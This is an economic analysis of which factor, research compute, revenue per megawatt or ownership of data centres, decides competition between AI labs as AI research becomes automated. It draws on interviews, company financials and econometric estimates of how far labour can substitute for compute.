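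They expected AI labour to help small experiments most. Writing the code for a small experiment usually takes longer than running it, so faster coding would let a lab run many more. Large experiments have less to gain, since researchers remove most bugs at small scale first and already use their chips carefully. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have rejected it.

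The researchers disagreed widely about how much a lab would gain by shrinking its experiments wherever possible.

| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Speed-up of experiments from running them at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 5% |
| 2 | about 3 times | more than the 1.5 to 2 times from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
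| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

The researcher who expected a tenfold gain from smaller experiments also expected by far the fastest progress. Most of the other estimates of the overall pace fall between 2 and 10, roughly what the formula gives for elasticities of 0.5 to 0.83. These answers are weak support for the compute view. The sample is tiny and came from the interviewers' own contacts, and compute kept growing in the scenario, which should have made progress faster than the formula allows with fixed chips.

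### Starting late with more chips

Growing compute also makes it easier to repeat work that someone else has already done. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates this effect for a lab that pauses development to do safety research. The paper is about limiting the danger from AI, but its arithmetic also applies to a lab that starts late.

In the model, the speed of research depends on the capability of the lab's own AI and on how much compute it devotes to research. If total compute *K* grows at a rate *G*, a lab that starts *τ* months late can match the research compute of a punctual lab at the same stage, *u* months after starting:

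*x* × e^(−*Gτ*) × *K*(*τ* + *u*) = *x* × *K*(*u*)

If a lab that starts on time spends a share *x* of its compute on research, a lab that starts *τ* years later needs to spend only *x* × e^(−*Gτ*), where *G* is the annual growth rate of compute. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. If the first lab used half of its compute for research, a lab that starts a year later can follow the same path with one eighth of its own. It can use the rest for customers or safety research.

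The late lab doesn't catch up this way, since it reaches every milestone exactly a year late. To close the gap, it has to put more compute into research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and that the punctual lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If the late lab also put half of its compute into research, it would make the same progress in about 11 months and finish about five months after the punctual lab.

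A rival with fewer chips can't do this. If it started a year late with a quarter of the leader's compute, it would have to use half of that compute on research, the same share as the leader, just to stay a year behind. The calculation also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew only two and a half times in a year, roughly what Patel estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, a late lab with as much compute as the leader would need a fifth of it to follow the leader's path, rather than an eighth. Gan's model leaves out rivals, so it doesn't cover what the leader might do with its year in front, such as winning customers and using their money to buy more chips.

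## The view that revenue from automating other work wins

The chip lab keeps its advantage only while the algorithm lab can't afford more chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so if one of them earns more per chip than its rivals, it can offer more for additional chips. On this view, the lab whose AI does the most valuable work for paying customers will win, because it will also end up with the most compute for research.

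Dylan Patel made this argument in his August 2026 interview. It depends on revenue per megawatt, a company's yearly income from each megawatt of data centre power it uses. A megawatt of AI compute costs about $10 million to $15 million a year. When OpenAI served GPT-4 on the Nvidia chips of the time, it earned less than the chips cost. Anthropic has since earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, according to Patel, which leaves it most of that revenue to spend on training.

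### How a lab outbids the others

Almost anyone can make a profit on compute at $10 million to $15 million a megawatt. Patel's example is someone who gets a rack of recent Nvidia chips, downloads Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights are free, and sells access to it. If the price rose to $25 million, many of these buyers would have to drop out, but a lab that earns $50 million a megawatt would not. SpaceX rented some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, at prices Patel puts at $25 million to $40 million, instead of keeping them all for its own Grok models.

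Revenue per megawatt depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a megawatt can process, and on what customers pay for them. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the first four months of 2026. If a megawatt cost $12.5 million throughout, its revenue rose from about $20 million to $42 million. Most of the gain came from tokens becoming cheaper to produce. On one type of Nvidia chip, better software alone made the same model run about 14 times as fast. Customers also moved from Claude Sonnet to the more expensive Claude Opus.

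Competition would normally reduce such margins. Nishball and colleagues doubt that it will, because customers pay far more for the best model and no lab has enough chips to serve the whole market. Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Opus, yet it put very little pressure on Opus's price.

That protects a lab only while its model is among the best. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Patel's own main worry is that regulation or safety concerns will stop labs from releasing their best models. Cheaper models would then become competitive again, and the labs could no longer outbid everyone else. A lab that withheld its best model to protect a research lead would run the same risk.

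### What the $50 million covers

Patel uses the $50 million figure for compute that serves customers, but elsewhere in the interview he gives figures "blended across the company". The difference matters a great deal because he estimates that only about 40% of a typical lab's compute serves customers.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the figure covers only the chips serving customers. The company earned about $17 billion in the third quarter, when it may have had around 3.5 gigawatts of compute, midway between the 2 gigawatts it had at the start of the year and the 5 gigawatts Patel expects by the end. That is about $19 million a year per megawatt of its total compute. If 40% of the compute was serving customers, each of those megawatts earned just under $50 million a year.

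Anthropic's costs also support this. According to the research firm Sacra, the company's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. If every megawatt earned $50 million and cost $12.5 million, the ratio would be 4. If every megawatt cost that much but only 40% of them earned the $50 million, the ratio would be 1.6.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) give a much higher figure in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, calculating that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 million a year from a megawatt that costs about $12 million. The figure comes from a simulation of recent Nvidia chips serving customers who pay by the token, so it is closer to a best case than an average. Both this figure and the margin estimate come from Patel's own firm, so neither independently supports his argument.

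The figure also depends on which chips count as a lab's own. Patel counts the chips that Amazon uses to sell Claude as Anthropic's, although the two companies share the revenue. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to receive 20% of what Microsoft earned from hosting its models but has received nothing since April 2026. If the chips Microsoft uses for this hosting count as OpenAI's, they lower OpenAI's revenue per megawatt however well its models sell.

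### The loop in dollars

Suppose a lab rents a megawatt of compute for $12.5 million a year and earns $50 million by serving customers with it. It has $37.5 million left, enough to rent three more. If it could find customers for all four at the same price, it could afford 16 megawatts the year after.

The loop is much weaker when compute is expensive. If new compute costs $40 million a megawatt, the same $37.5 million surplus rents slightly less than one megawatt. Once the lab also has to pay $40 million for the megawatt it already has, its surplus falls to $10 million, which rents a quarter of a megawatt.

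Labs that signed long contracts early therefore have an advantage. In an earlier interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel said that Anthropic had been cautious about signing such contracts while OpenAI signed as many as it could. When Anthropic's revenue took off, it had to look for chips at the last minute and pay more for them. High revenue per megawatt still helped, but part of that revenue went to whoever had spare chips.

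A lab also has to pay for the chips it uses for research, which earn nothing that year. If 40% of its compute serves customers and earns $50 million a megawatt, the average across all its compute is $20 million a megawatt.

| Yearly price of a megawatt | Extra megawatts that one serving customers can pay for | Surplus per megawatt across the whole lab |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | 3 | $7.5 million |
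| $20 million | 1.5 | none |
| $25 million | 1 | loss of $5 million |
| $40 million | 0.25 | loss of $20 million |

At an average price of $12.5 million, the lab can expand its compute by 60% in a year from its own revenue, before paying salaries. If the average is above $20 million, it needs investors just to keep the chips it has. It can still pay $40 million for some chips if the rest are cheap enough to keep the average at or below $20 million.

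This is a weak point in Patel's argument, because a company with no research to fund can bid more than a lab. Microsoft has full access to OpenAI's models and pays none of the training costs. It could use every extra megawatt to sell those models, and would profit at any price below what customers pay, so it could outbid OpenAI for chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think it realistic that Microsoft would rent three gigawatts from SpaceX at $50 million a megawatt.

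The revenue loop can also turn better algorithms into more chips. If the algorithm lab's methods cut the costs of both training and serving customers to a third, it can do as much paid work with one gigawatt as the chip lab does with three. If each lab earns $50 billion a year and rents compute at $12.5 billion a gigawatt, the algorithm lab has $37.5 billion left and the chip lab has $12.5 billion. The algorithm lab can then add three gigawatts and the chip lab only one, so both end up with four, and the algorithm lab still has the better algorithms. But better training methods don't always make a model cheaper to run. If serving costs stayed the same, the algorithm lab would earn a third as much as the chip lab and could afford only a third of the chips.

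In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the revenue loop can accelerate without better algorithms. If a lab's spending on compute rises in proportion to its revenue, this requires each doubling of training compute to produce a model that more than doubles revenue. They assume that the lab's purchases don't much affect the price of chips, which is less plausible for a lab trying to buy a large share of the world's supply. They have not yet estimated whether any lab meets the condition.

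### Selling AI labour or using it

A lab can sell the work of its AI or use the same chips for its own research. Patel expects labs to use a falling share of their compute for sales, even as each megawatt they sell earns more. He gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that buys a lot of AI. If Jane Street could make $200 million from a megawatt, it might pay Anthropic $100 million for it. But if Anthropic expected research on the same chips to add more than that to its future earnings, it would do better to keep them for research. The amounts are hypothetical, and nobody has published a good estimate of what a megawatt of research is worth.

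Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the interview, objected that shareholders would resist moving compute from customers to research. Suppose a lab has 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and moves 10% of that capacity from customers to research and training. If each megawatt earns $100 million a year, the lab gives up $200 billion in annual revenue. If the share of its compute serving customers falls from 40% to 30%, the better model would have to earn a third more per megawatt just to restore the lost revenue.

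Dylan Patel's answer was that executives and boards would rather build artificial general intelligence than pay dividends or buy back shares, because they expect it to be far more profitable. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing supports his view that a company's leaders will make this choice. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. In the filing, Anthropic also presents "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of its business plan, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors will therefore know about the plan when they buy shares, but they could still refuse to buy new ones, which would matter if the lab needed more money for chips.

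A bigger difficulty is that selling can also fund research compute. At $12.5 million a megawatt, the $200 billion would rent another 16 gigawatts, eight times as much as the lab kept back by not selling. At that price, a lab that wanted to do as much research as possible would sell more now and use the revenue to rent chips.

Patel's prediction makes sense if the lab can't get those chips. He expects the whole world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027, so a lab that tried to rent 16 more would push up the price. It would probably also have to wait for them, whereas it could use the two gigawatts it already has for research immediately. As compute becomes scarcer and its price rises, the lab's revenue buys less of it. If a megawatt earns $50 million in a year and costs $12.5 million, its revenue pays for four megawatts. If the cost rises to $40 million, the same revenue pays for only 1.25, and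 a lab in a hurry might well prefer to use the megawatt it has for research.

Patel thinks the shift has already begun, but the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic was adding compute every month in mid-2026, but its monthly revenue gains had stopped growing, so he concluded that more of the new chips were going to research. The fall in the ratio of revenue to compute expense, from 2.08 to 1.72, would fit this. However, Anthropic attributes its lower margin mainly to expensive short-term compute, and Mowshowitz's account of unpopular models would also explain weaker revenue.

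### Where the value of automation lies

The revenue view depends on a very large market for AI labour outside the labs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work, even after AI could do research.

Erdil and Barnett began with how much research has contributed to growth. Output per hour of work in the US grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Company-funded research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and company and public research together accounted for about 0.4, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. They also estimated that the economy spends 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. So an AI company looking for the most valuable work to automate should look mainly outside research.

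They recognised that these figures may understate the effect of research, since other companies copy its results. But they calculated that even if research caused all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important. The other tasks required abilities such as handling samples, using equipment or managing long projects. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs. They advised AI labs to build agents that can browse the internet and use office software, which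 they thought would be more profitable than models that help scientists with hard problems.

The argument is stronger for research in general than for AI research, most of which happens on computers and doesn't require handling toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett treated AI research separately, relying mainly on the shortage of compute for experiments.

Erdil and Barnett also measured value to the whole economy, while a lab cares about what it can earn itself. They saw it as a drawback of research that the company doing it captures only part of the benefit. But research also keeps a frontier lab's model good enough to sell at a high price. Broad automation could therefore be worth more to the world even if the lab gains more from using another megawatt for research. So Erdil and Barnett's account of where revenue will come from is compatible with Patel's prediction that labs will sell a falling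 share of their compute.

### If AI gets better only at research

Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes much better at AI research without becoming much better at most paid work. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could keep accelerating even if AI became no more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

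Research might accelerate without revenue because some work is easier to check. An automated researcher can measure whether a change makes a program faster, and it can try thousands of changes. Finding out whether a business strategy was good may take years, and there may be little data to learn from. In the model, broad capabilities accelerate along with algorithms only if each algorithmic improvement keeps adding enough to them. If a shortage of data shrinks that contribution quickly, research can accelerate while revenue does not. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, whereas Erdil and Barnett expected ordinary jobs to be automated first.

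A long acceleration confined to AI research would count against the revenue view. The lab with the best automated researchers could pull ahead before its rival's sales had paid for enough new chips to matter. The lab with more customers might even be at a disadvantage if it had promised them chips it now wanted for research.

But narrow and paid work overlap. Cunningham and colleagues include much of mathematics and coding among the tasks that a narrow acceleration could cover, and companies already pay a great deal for AI that writes software. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make AI better at other work.

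Narrow progress could also raise revenue by making existing models cheaper to run. Automated researchers should be good at making models run faster, because they can easily measure the result. If a lab could serve the same model with half the chips, its revenue per megawatt would double, provided it had enough customers waiting and didn't have to cut its prices. Nishball and colleagues' finding that cheaper tokens did most to raise Anthropic's margins suggests that such improvements can be worth a lot. The revenue gains can't continue indefinitely, though, because customers will want only so much of the work that the existing model can do.

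## The view that the owners of data centres win

On this view, the advantage goes to whoever pays for the chips and the data centres. A lab that earns $50 million a megawatt can outbid everyone else for the use of chips, but only after somebody has bought them and built a data centre for them. Data centres take years to build and cost tens of billions of dollars, so the few companies that can pay in advance decide how much compute exists and, later, who uses it.

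Patel expects the labs to win the bidding, but one of his comparisons supports the opposing view. He thinks that in 2027 the labs will have revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, data centres and power) will be around $2 trillion. The labs can't yet fund that from what they earn, as Patel acknowledges, so someone else has to.

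### What a balance sheet does

A company that builds a data centre from its balance sheet uses money from its existing businesses, or borrows money that their income can repay. Google, for example, can pay for a data centre with profits from search advertising, and its lenders expect those profits to continue even if the data centre has no customers.

A small cloud company has no such profits. Its bank will depend on rent from the data centre for repayment, so the bank usually wants a contract with a reliable customer before it lends. The company has to find that customer and get the loan before it can order the chips, whereas a hyperscaler can order them before it has a customer. If demand jumps in the meantime, the hyperscaler has capacity to sell while the small company is still building.

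Suppose a megawatt costs $12.5 million a year to provide. The small company signs a customer in advance at $15 million and makes $2.5 million. The hyperscaler builds without a customer. If compute is scarce when the site opens, it can charge $30 million, but if there is a glut, only $8 million. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it makes $6.5 million on average. But it loses $4.5 million in a glut, and a small company with large debts might not survive that loss.

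A hyperscaler with its own AI lab can also keep those chips for research during a glut. If that research is worth $12 million a megawatt to the lab, the hyperscaler loses only $0.5 million a megawatt, and its average gain rises to $8.5 million. These prices are hypothetical, but $30 million is within the range that Patel says SpaceX charged for some of its chips.

The example assumes that the owner hasn't already promised the chips to anyone, but cloud companies sell much of their capacity years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Microsoft had $677 billion of signed commercial business still to deliver, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, and Amazon's cloud division had $578 billion. Such contracts protect an owner against a glut, but they stop it from moving the chips to its own lab if research becomes more valuable.

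Cheap borrowing seems to matter less than the freedom to build early, and hyperscalers don't always borrow cheaply. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Meta sold $12.55 billion of bonds for a data centre in Texas at 7.5% interest, 2.875 percentage points above the rate on ten-year US government debt. OpenAI's plan for a ten-gigawatt site in Ohio involves up to $500 billion of debt, or $50 million a megawatt. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt adds $0.5 million a year to the cost of a megawatt, so a company that paid four points more than Meta would spend an extra $2 million. That is a real handicap for a company that rents out the megawatt for $10 million to $15 million, but a lab that earns $50 million from it could easily afford the extra interest.

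### What the owners spend

The table gives capital expenditure and free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on long-lived assets. The quarterly figures are for July to September 2026.

| Company | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
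| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | about $170 billion |
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | about $220 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Together the four spent about $207 billion in three months, roughly twelve times Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX and puts the six companies' spending at $1 trillion a year, three times the rate at the start of 2025.

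Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, notes that Alphabet's capital expenditure for the quarter exceeded the $39.2 billion operating income of the division that includes Search and YouTube. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling bonds and raised another $12.4 billion by selling new shares. It bought back no shares. The $41.1 billion it raised was more than four times the quarter's $9.1 billion shortfall in free cash flow, so it was also raising money for future spending. To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend at least another $63 billion by the end of December.

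Microsoft is the exception. Its operations brought in $58 billion in the quarter, enough to cover its spending and return $10.2 billion to shareholders. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, the company had not yet turned to the debt markets, though its capital expenditure included $7.4 billion of finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in instalments. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive for the rest of its financial year.

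Amazon had the $42.4 billion shortfall even though its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to September (Amazon, 2026). Chief executive Andy Jassy still expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, though this includes robots and satellites as well as AI (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

Meta has the least financial room. Its revenue for the quarter was $64.6 billion, nearly all from advertising (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). But costs rose much faster than revenue, and operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Free cash flow was only slightly negative, but a forecast in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) implies that Meta will spend at least as fast in the final quarter. Unlike Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Meta has no large cloud business whose customers would use its spare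 chips.

### The bet on self-improving AI

At a summit in Berkeley at the start of August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, explained why companies would spend so far ahead of their revenue. Bao reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Sekhon said the core investment case for the industry's capital expenditure was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that creates better versions of itself. Sekhon called the spending the biggest scientific bet in the history of civilisation, larger than the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project.

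Sekhon also said that AI revenue could not yet support the spending, and warned that data centres might open before the revenue arrived. Alphabet's third-quarter results fit this. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) shows that Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating income reached $11.1 billion. Alphabet's capital expenditure, however, was more than four times that operating income. The comparison overstates the problem, because Alphabet will use its purchases for years and not all of them are for the cloud business.

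If Sekhon is right about the investment case, the companies that benefit are those that can afford to wait for revenue. Sekhon thought present systems were far from true self-improvement but expected it within a few years. On a panel at the same summit, DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba suggested 2027 or 2028. A company that waited for proof before it started building might have to wait another two years for its chips. One that built early would have them ready, if it could survive the gap in revenue.

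Owners give different reasons for spending, though. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud sales to grow by 40% in each of the next two years, and says customers take new chips almost as fast as Amazon installs them. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which makes more sense for meeting current demand than for preparing for a distant breakthrough. Sekhon's account may therefore fit Google better than the industry as a whole. A company that builds for paying customers will also find it harder to take the chips back for research.

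### How an owner shares in a lab's gains

A data centre's owner can profit from automated research without having a leading lab. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and rights to a share of revenue, and that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change supplier and could give the cloud company sensitive technical information.

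Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers can be worth more to them than their cloud businesses. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). That was more than three times its cloud division's operating income that quarter. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's last fundraising round, a 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion, more than Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026. Microsoft's percentage may have fallen since late 2025 if OpenAI has issued new shares.

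A data-centre owner that holds shares in an AI lab gains when they rise in value, even if the lab moves its work to another company's data centres. But the gain doesn't pay for chips unless the owner sells the shares or borrows against them, and it can reverse. Alphabet, which owns shares in Anthropic, gained $10.7 billion on all its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2025 and lost $8.7 billion on them a year later.

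Anthropic's $121.3 billion cloud commitment to Google would yield about $44 billion of operating profit if Google earned its cloud division's average margin of 36% on it. A customer that large has probably negotiated a lower price, so the profit could be well below that. Google would earn more if Anthropic did well enough to rent extra chips.

A cloud company that sells a lab's models to its own customers can share the revenue with the lab. Microsoft used to pass 20% of this revenue to OpenAI but now keeps all of it, before the cost of the chips. Amazon still shares its Claude revenue with Anthropic. It sells Claude through Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies. The number of tokens Bedrock processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year.

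Bao (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports that Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years, with most businesses using several at once. This would suit Amazon very well, because customers would switch easily between models while staying on the same cloud, and no lab could demand a much larger share of the revenue. But if automated research puts one lab far ahead, every cloud company will need that lab's model, and the lab can set the terms. Jassy's forecast therefore depends on the software loop not giving any lab such a lead.

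An owner that designs its own chips pays Nvidia less and can sell the chips to labs that want their own data centres. Google already sells its chips, called TPUs, as complete systems, and these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth in the third quarter. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company didn't explain the increase, but Google may be preparing to deliver more of these systems. Amazon plans to offer Trainium, its own AI chip, outside its cloud by the end of 2027. An owner that rents out a chip can use it again when the contract ends, but loses that option if it sells the chip.

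Some of the ties that worried the FTC staff have loosened. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Amazon now sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside Claude. Anthropic signed for several more gigawatts from Amazon and Google in April 2026, but also added a smaller supplier, CoreWeave. A lab with four suppliers has more bargaining power than a lab with one, though it still has to rent its computing capacity.

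### What Google does with its chips

If owning chips were enough to win, Google DeepMind should have had far more compute than any lab that rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This was about five million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. About four million were probably running, since new chips take time to install.

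Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes chips that run Gemini for business customers as well as those Google rents to outsiders. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's total, including the chips that serve Gemini through the cloud, was slightly under half of Google's compute, or just under two million H100-equivalents.

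OpenAI rented about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers might bring the total to about 2.1 million. So the largest owner of AI compute may have given its own lab no more than OpenAI rented. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents but used many of them for advertising and recommendations, so its lab probably had less than OpenAI.

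These estimates are rough, and by themselves they don't show that ownership is unimportant. Google could have given DeepMind more chips. Moving a fifth of the cloud division's chips to DeepMind would have added about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of OpenAI's total. If all of Google Cloud's revenue came evenly from its AI chips, this would cost about $6 billion a quarter at the latest rate. The true loss would be smaller because the division also sells ordinary cloud services and office software. Alphabet could afford that, but it might not be able to break its contracts with the customers who had rented the chips.

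Microsoft has directed computing capacity both to its own research and to customers. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that in October 2025 chief executive Satya Nadella said the company was turning down some business and had to fund its own research and models, because "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us". A year later, AlphaSense listed extra capacity for customers as one reason why revenue from Foundry, Microsoft's service for selling AI models, had more than tripled. Microsoft also aims to bring its own models to within three to six months of the leaders' at a fraction of the training cost. If it succeeds, it may never need to give its researchers as many chips as OpenAI does.

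An owner whose lab is behind is often better off renting out its compute. If its own models would earn $20 million from a megawatt and a leading lab will pay $30 million, it loses $10 million by keeping the megawatt. SpaceX evidently made a similar calculation when it leased chips to Anthropic. But the compute then goes to a rival, whose researchers can use it to get further ahead. In that case, the owners earn high returns while the leading labs build better AI, and owning the data centre doesn't make the owner's own lab any more likely to win.

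The owners could still refuse to rent out their compute. Patel estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to take 70–80% of all new compute in 2028 to reach a combined 100 gigawatts, and he is unsure whether Google, Meta or Amazon would sell that much. Ownership would matter most if an owner expected self-improving AI within a year. It might then turn down even a very high rent, because any chips it bought with the money would arrive too late. But refusing would be expensive and would benefit any owner that kept selling, so one company's refusal would not necessarily leave the labs short of compute.

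### When labs build their own

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to prepare for that possibility. In its stock market filing, quoted by Klein, Anthropic says it is developing data centres partly "to help reduce our dependence" on cloud companies. It plans to lease sites and power long term, buy some of the computing equipment itself, and pay specialist firms to run the facilities. Anthropic will therefore control more of its compute without owning the buildings.

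OpenAI plans to lead the design and financing of its 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia, which should open in 2028. The company expects to spend at least $20 billion on the project and at least another $10 billion on construction, before it buys any chips. The Ohio site would be three times as large. Together, the two sites would have more than twice the five gigawatts that Patel expects OpenAI to have at the end of 2026.

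These plans weaken the claim that hyperscalers will decide who gets compute, but they also show how much a strong balance sheet still matters. OpenAI may ask Nvidia to guarantee up to half of the $500 billion of debt for the Ohio project. Nvidia would have to repay the guaranteed part if OpenAI couldn't, which would protect the lenders much as a signed customer protects a small cloud company's bank. In return, OpenAI would buy Nvidia's chips. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, has agreed to sell Anthropic up to two gigawatts of chips and invest up to $5 billion in the company, and it may guarantee some of the debt on later data centres.

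So a lab can stop depending on the hyperscalers by relying on a chip supplier instead. That is probably a better position for the lab, because Nvidia has less reason than Google to keep the chips for itself. The capital view is then still right in a broader sense, because someone with a strong balance sheet has to back the labs, even if it isn't a hyperscaler.

Timing favours the hyperscalers for now. Anthropic and AMD hope to have their chips running in 2027 but haven't chosen the data centres, and the Georgia site won't open until 2028. Until then, the labs will rent most of their compute. If automated research speeds up sharply before these sites open, an owner with uncommitted chips could give its own lab an advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't quickly match. If it speeds up later, the two labs will have more compute that no competitor can withhold.

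## Can automated researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A lab that has to wait until 2028 for its own data centres may still learn more from each experiment in the meantime. The algorithm lab can keep up with a rival that has three times the chips if its automated researchers choose and design experiments well enough. Otherwise it will fall behind, however many copies of them it runs. In the substitution function, the outcome depends mainly on whether the elasticity *σ* is below 1, in which case extra labour can raise output only up to a limit.

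### What labs bought as compute got cheaper

The elasticity of 0.7 came from data on American factories. Whitfill and Wu instead estimated one from data on the AI labs OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Most were for DeepMind and OpenAI, since the Anthropic data start in 2022 and the DeepSeek data in 2023.

They inferred *σ* from prices. Compute became far cheaper over the period relative to researchers' wages. A lab that wants the cheapest mix of the two should respond by using more compute per researcher, and *σ* measures how strongly it responds:

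ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If *σ* is 2, the lab will use four times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute will double relative to its wage bill. If *σ* is 0.5, it will use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute will fall by about 30% relative to its wage bill.

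This first model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. At that value, the two would easily substitute for each other, and adding labour could increase research output without limit.

The second model allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

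*E* = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor *x* accounts for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run, *x* is 1,000. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

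Both results come from the fact that labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first model, compute was getting cheaper, and buyers spend a larger share on a cheaper input when it can easily replace the alternative. In the second, the compute for a training run was getting more expensive, because runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Labs spent a larger share on it anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

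The estimates differ by too much for chance to explain. After an allowance for doubtful data, the 95% range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first model and 0.7 or less for the second. The second range just includes the figure for manufacturing.

A software intelligence explosion is plausible under the first estimate if returns to research are high enough. Under the second, Whitfill and Wu show that it would happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

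### Problems with the data

The weakest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each lab's known models and assumed that research used a third as much, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research and development as on final training runs. Even if only half of that other spending went on experiments, the assumed research compute is more than ten times too low.

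An error of this kind does no harm if it is equally large every year, because it changes only the constant in the equation. Whitfill and Wu defend several other shortcuts in the same way. Their staff numbers include operations and product teams, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job adverts and salary websites, assuming that salary is 40% of total pay. Neither shortcut matters if the proportions stayed constant. But OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2016 and a very large business by 2024, so the research share of its staff probably fell.

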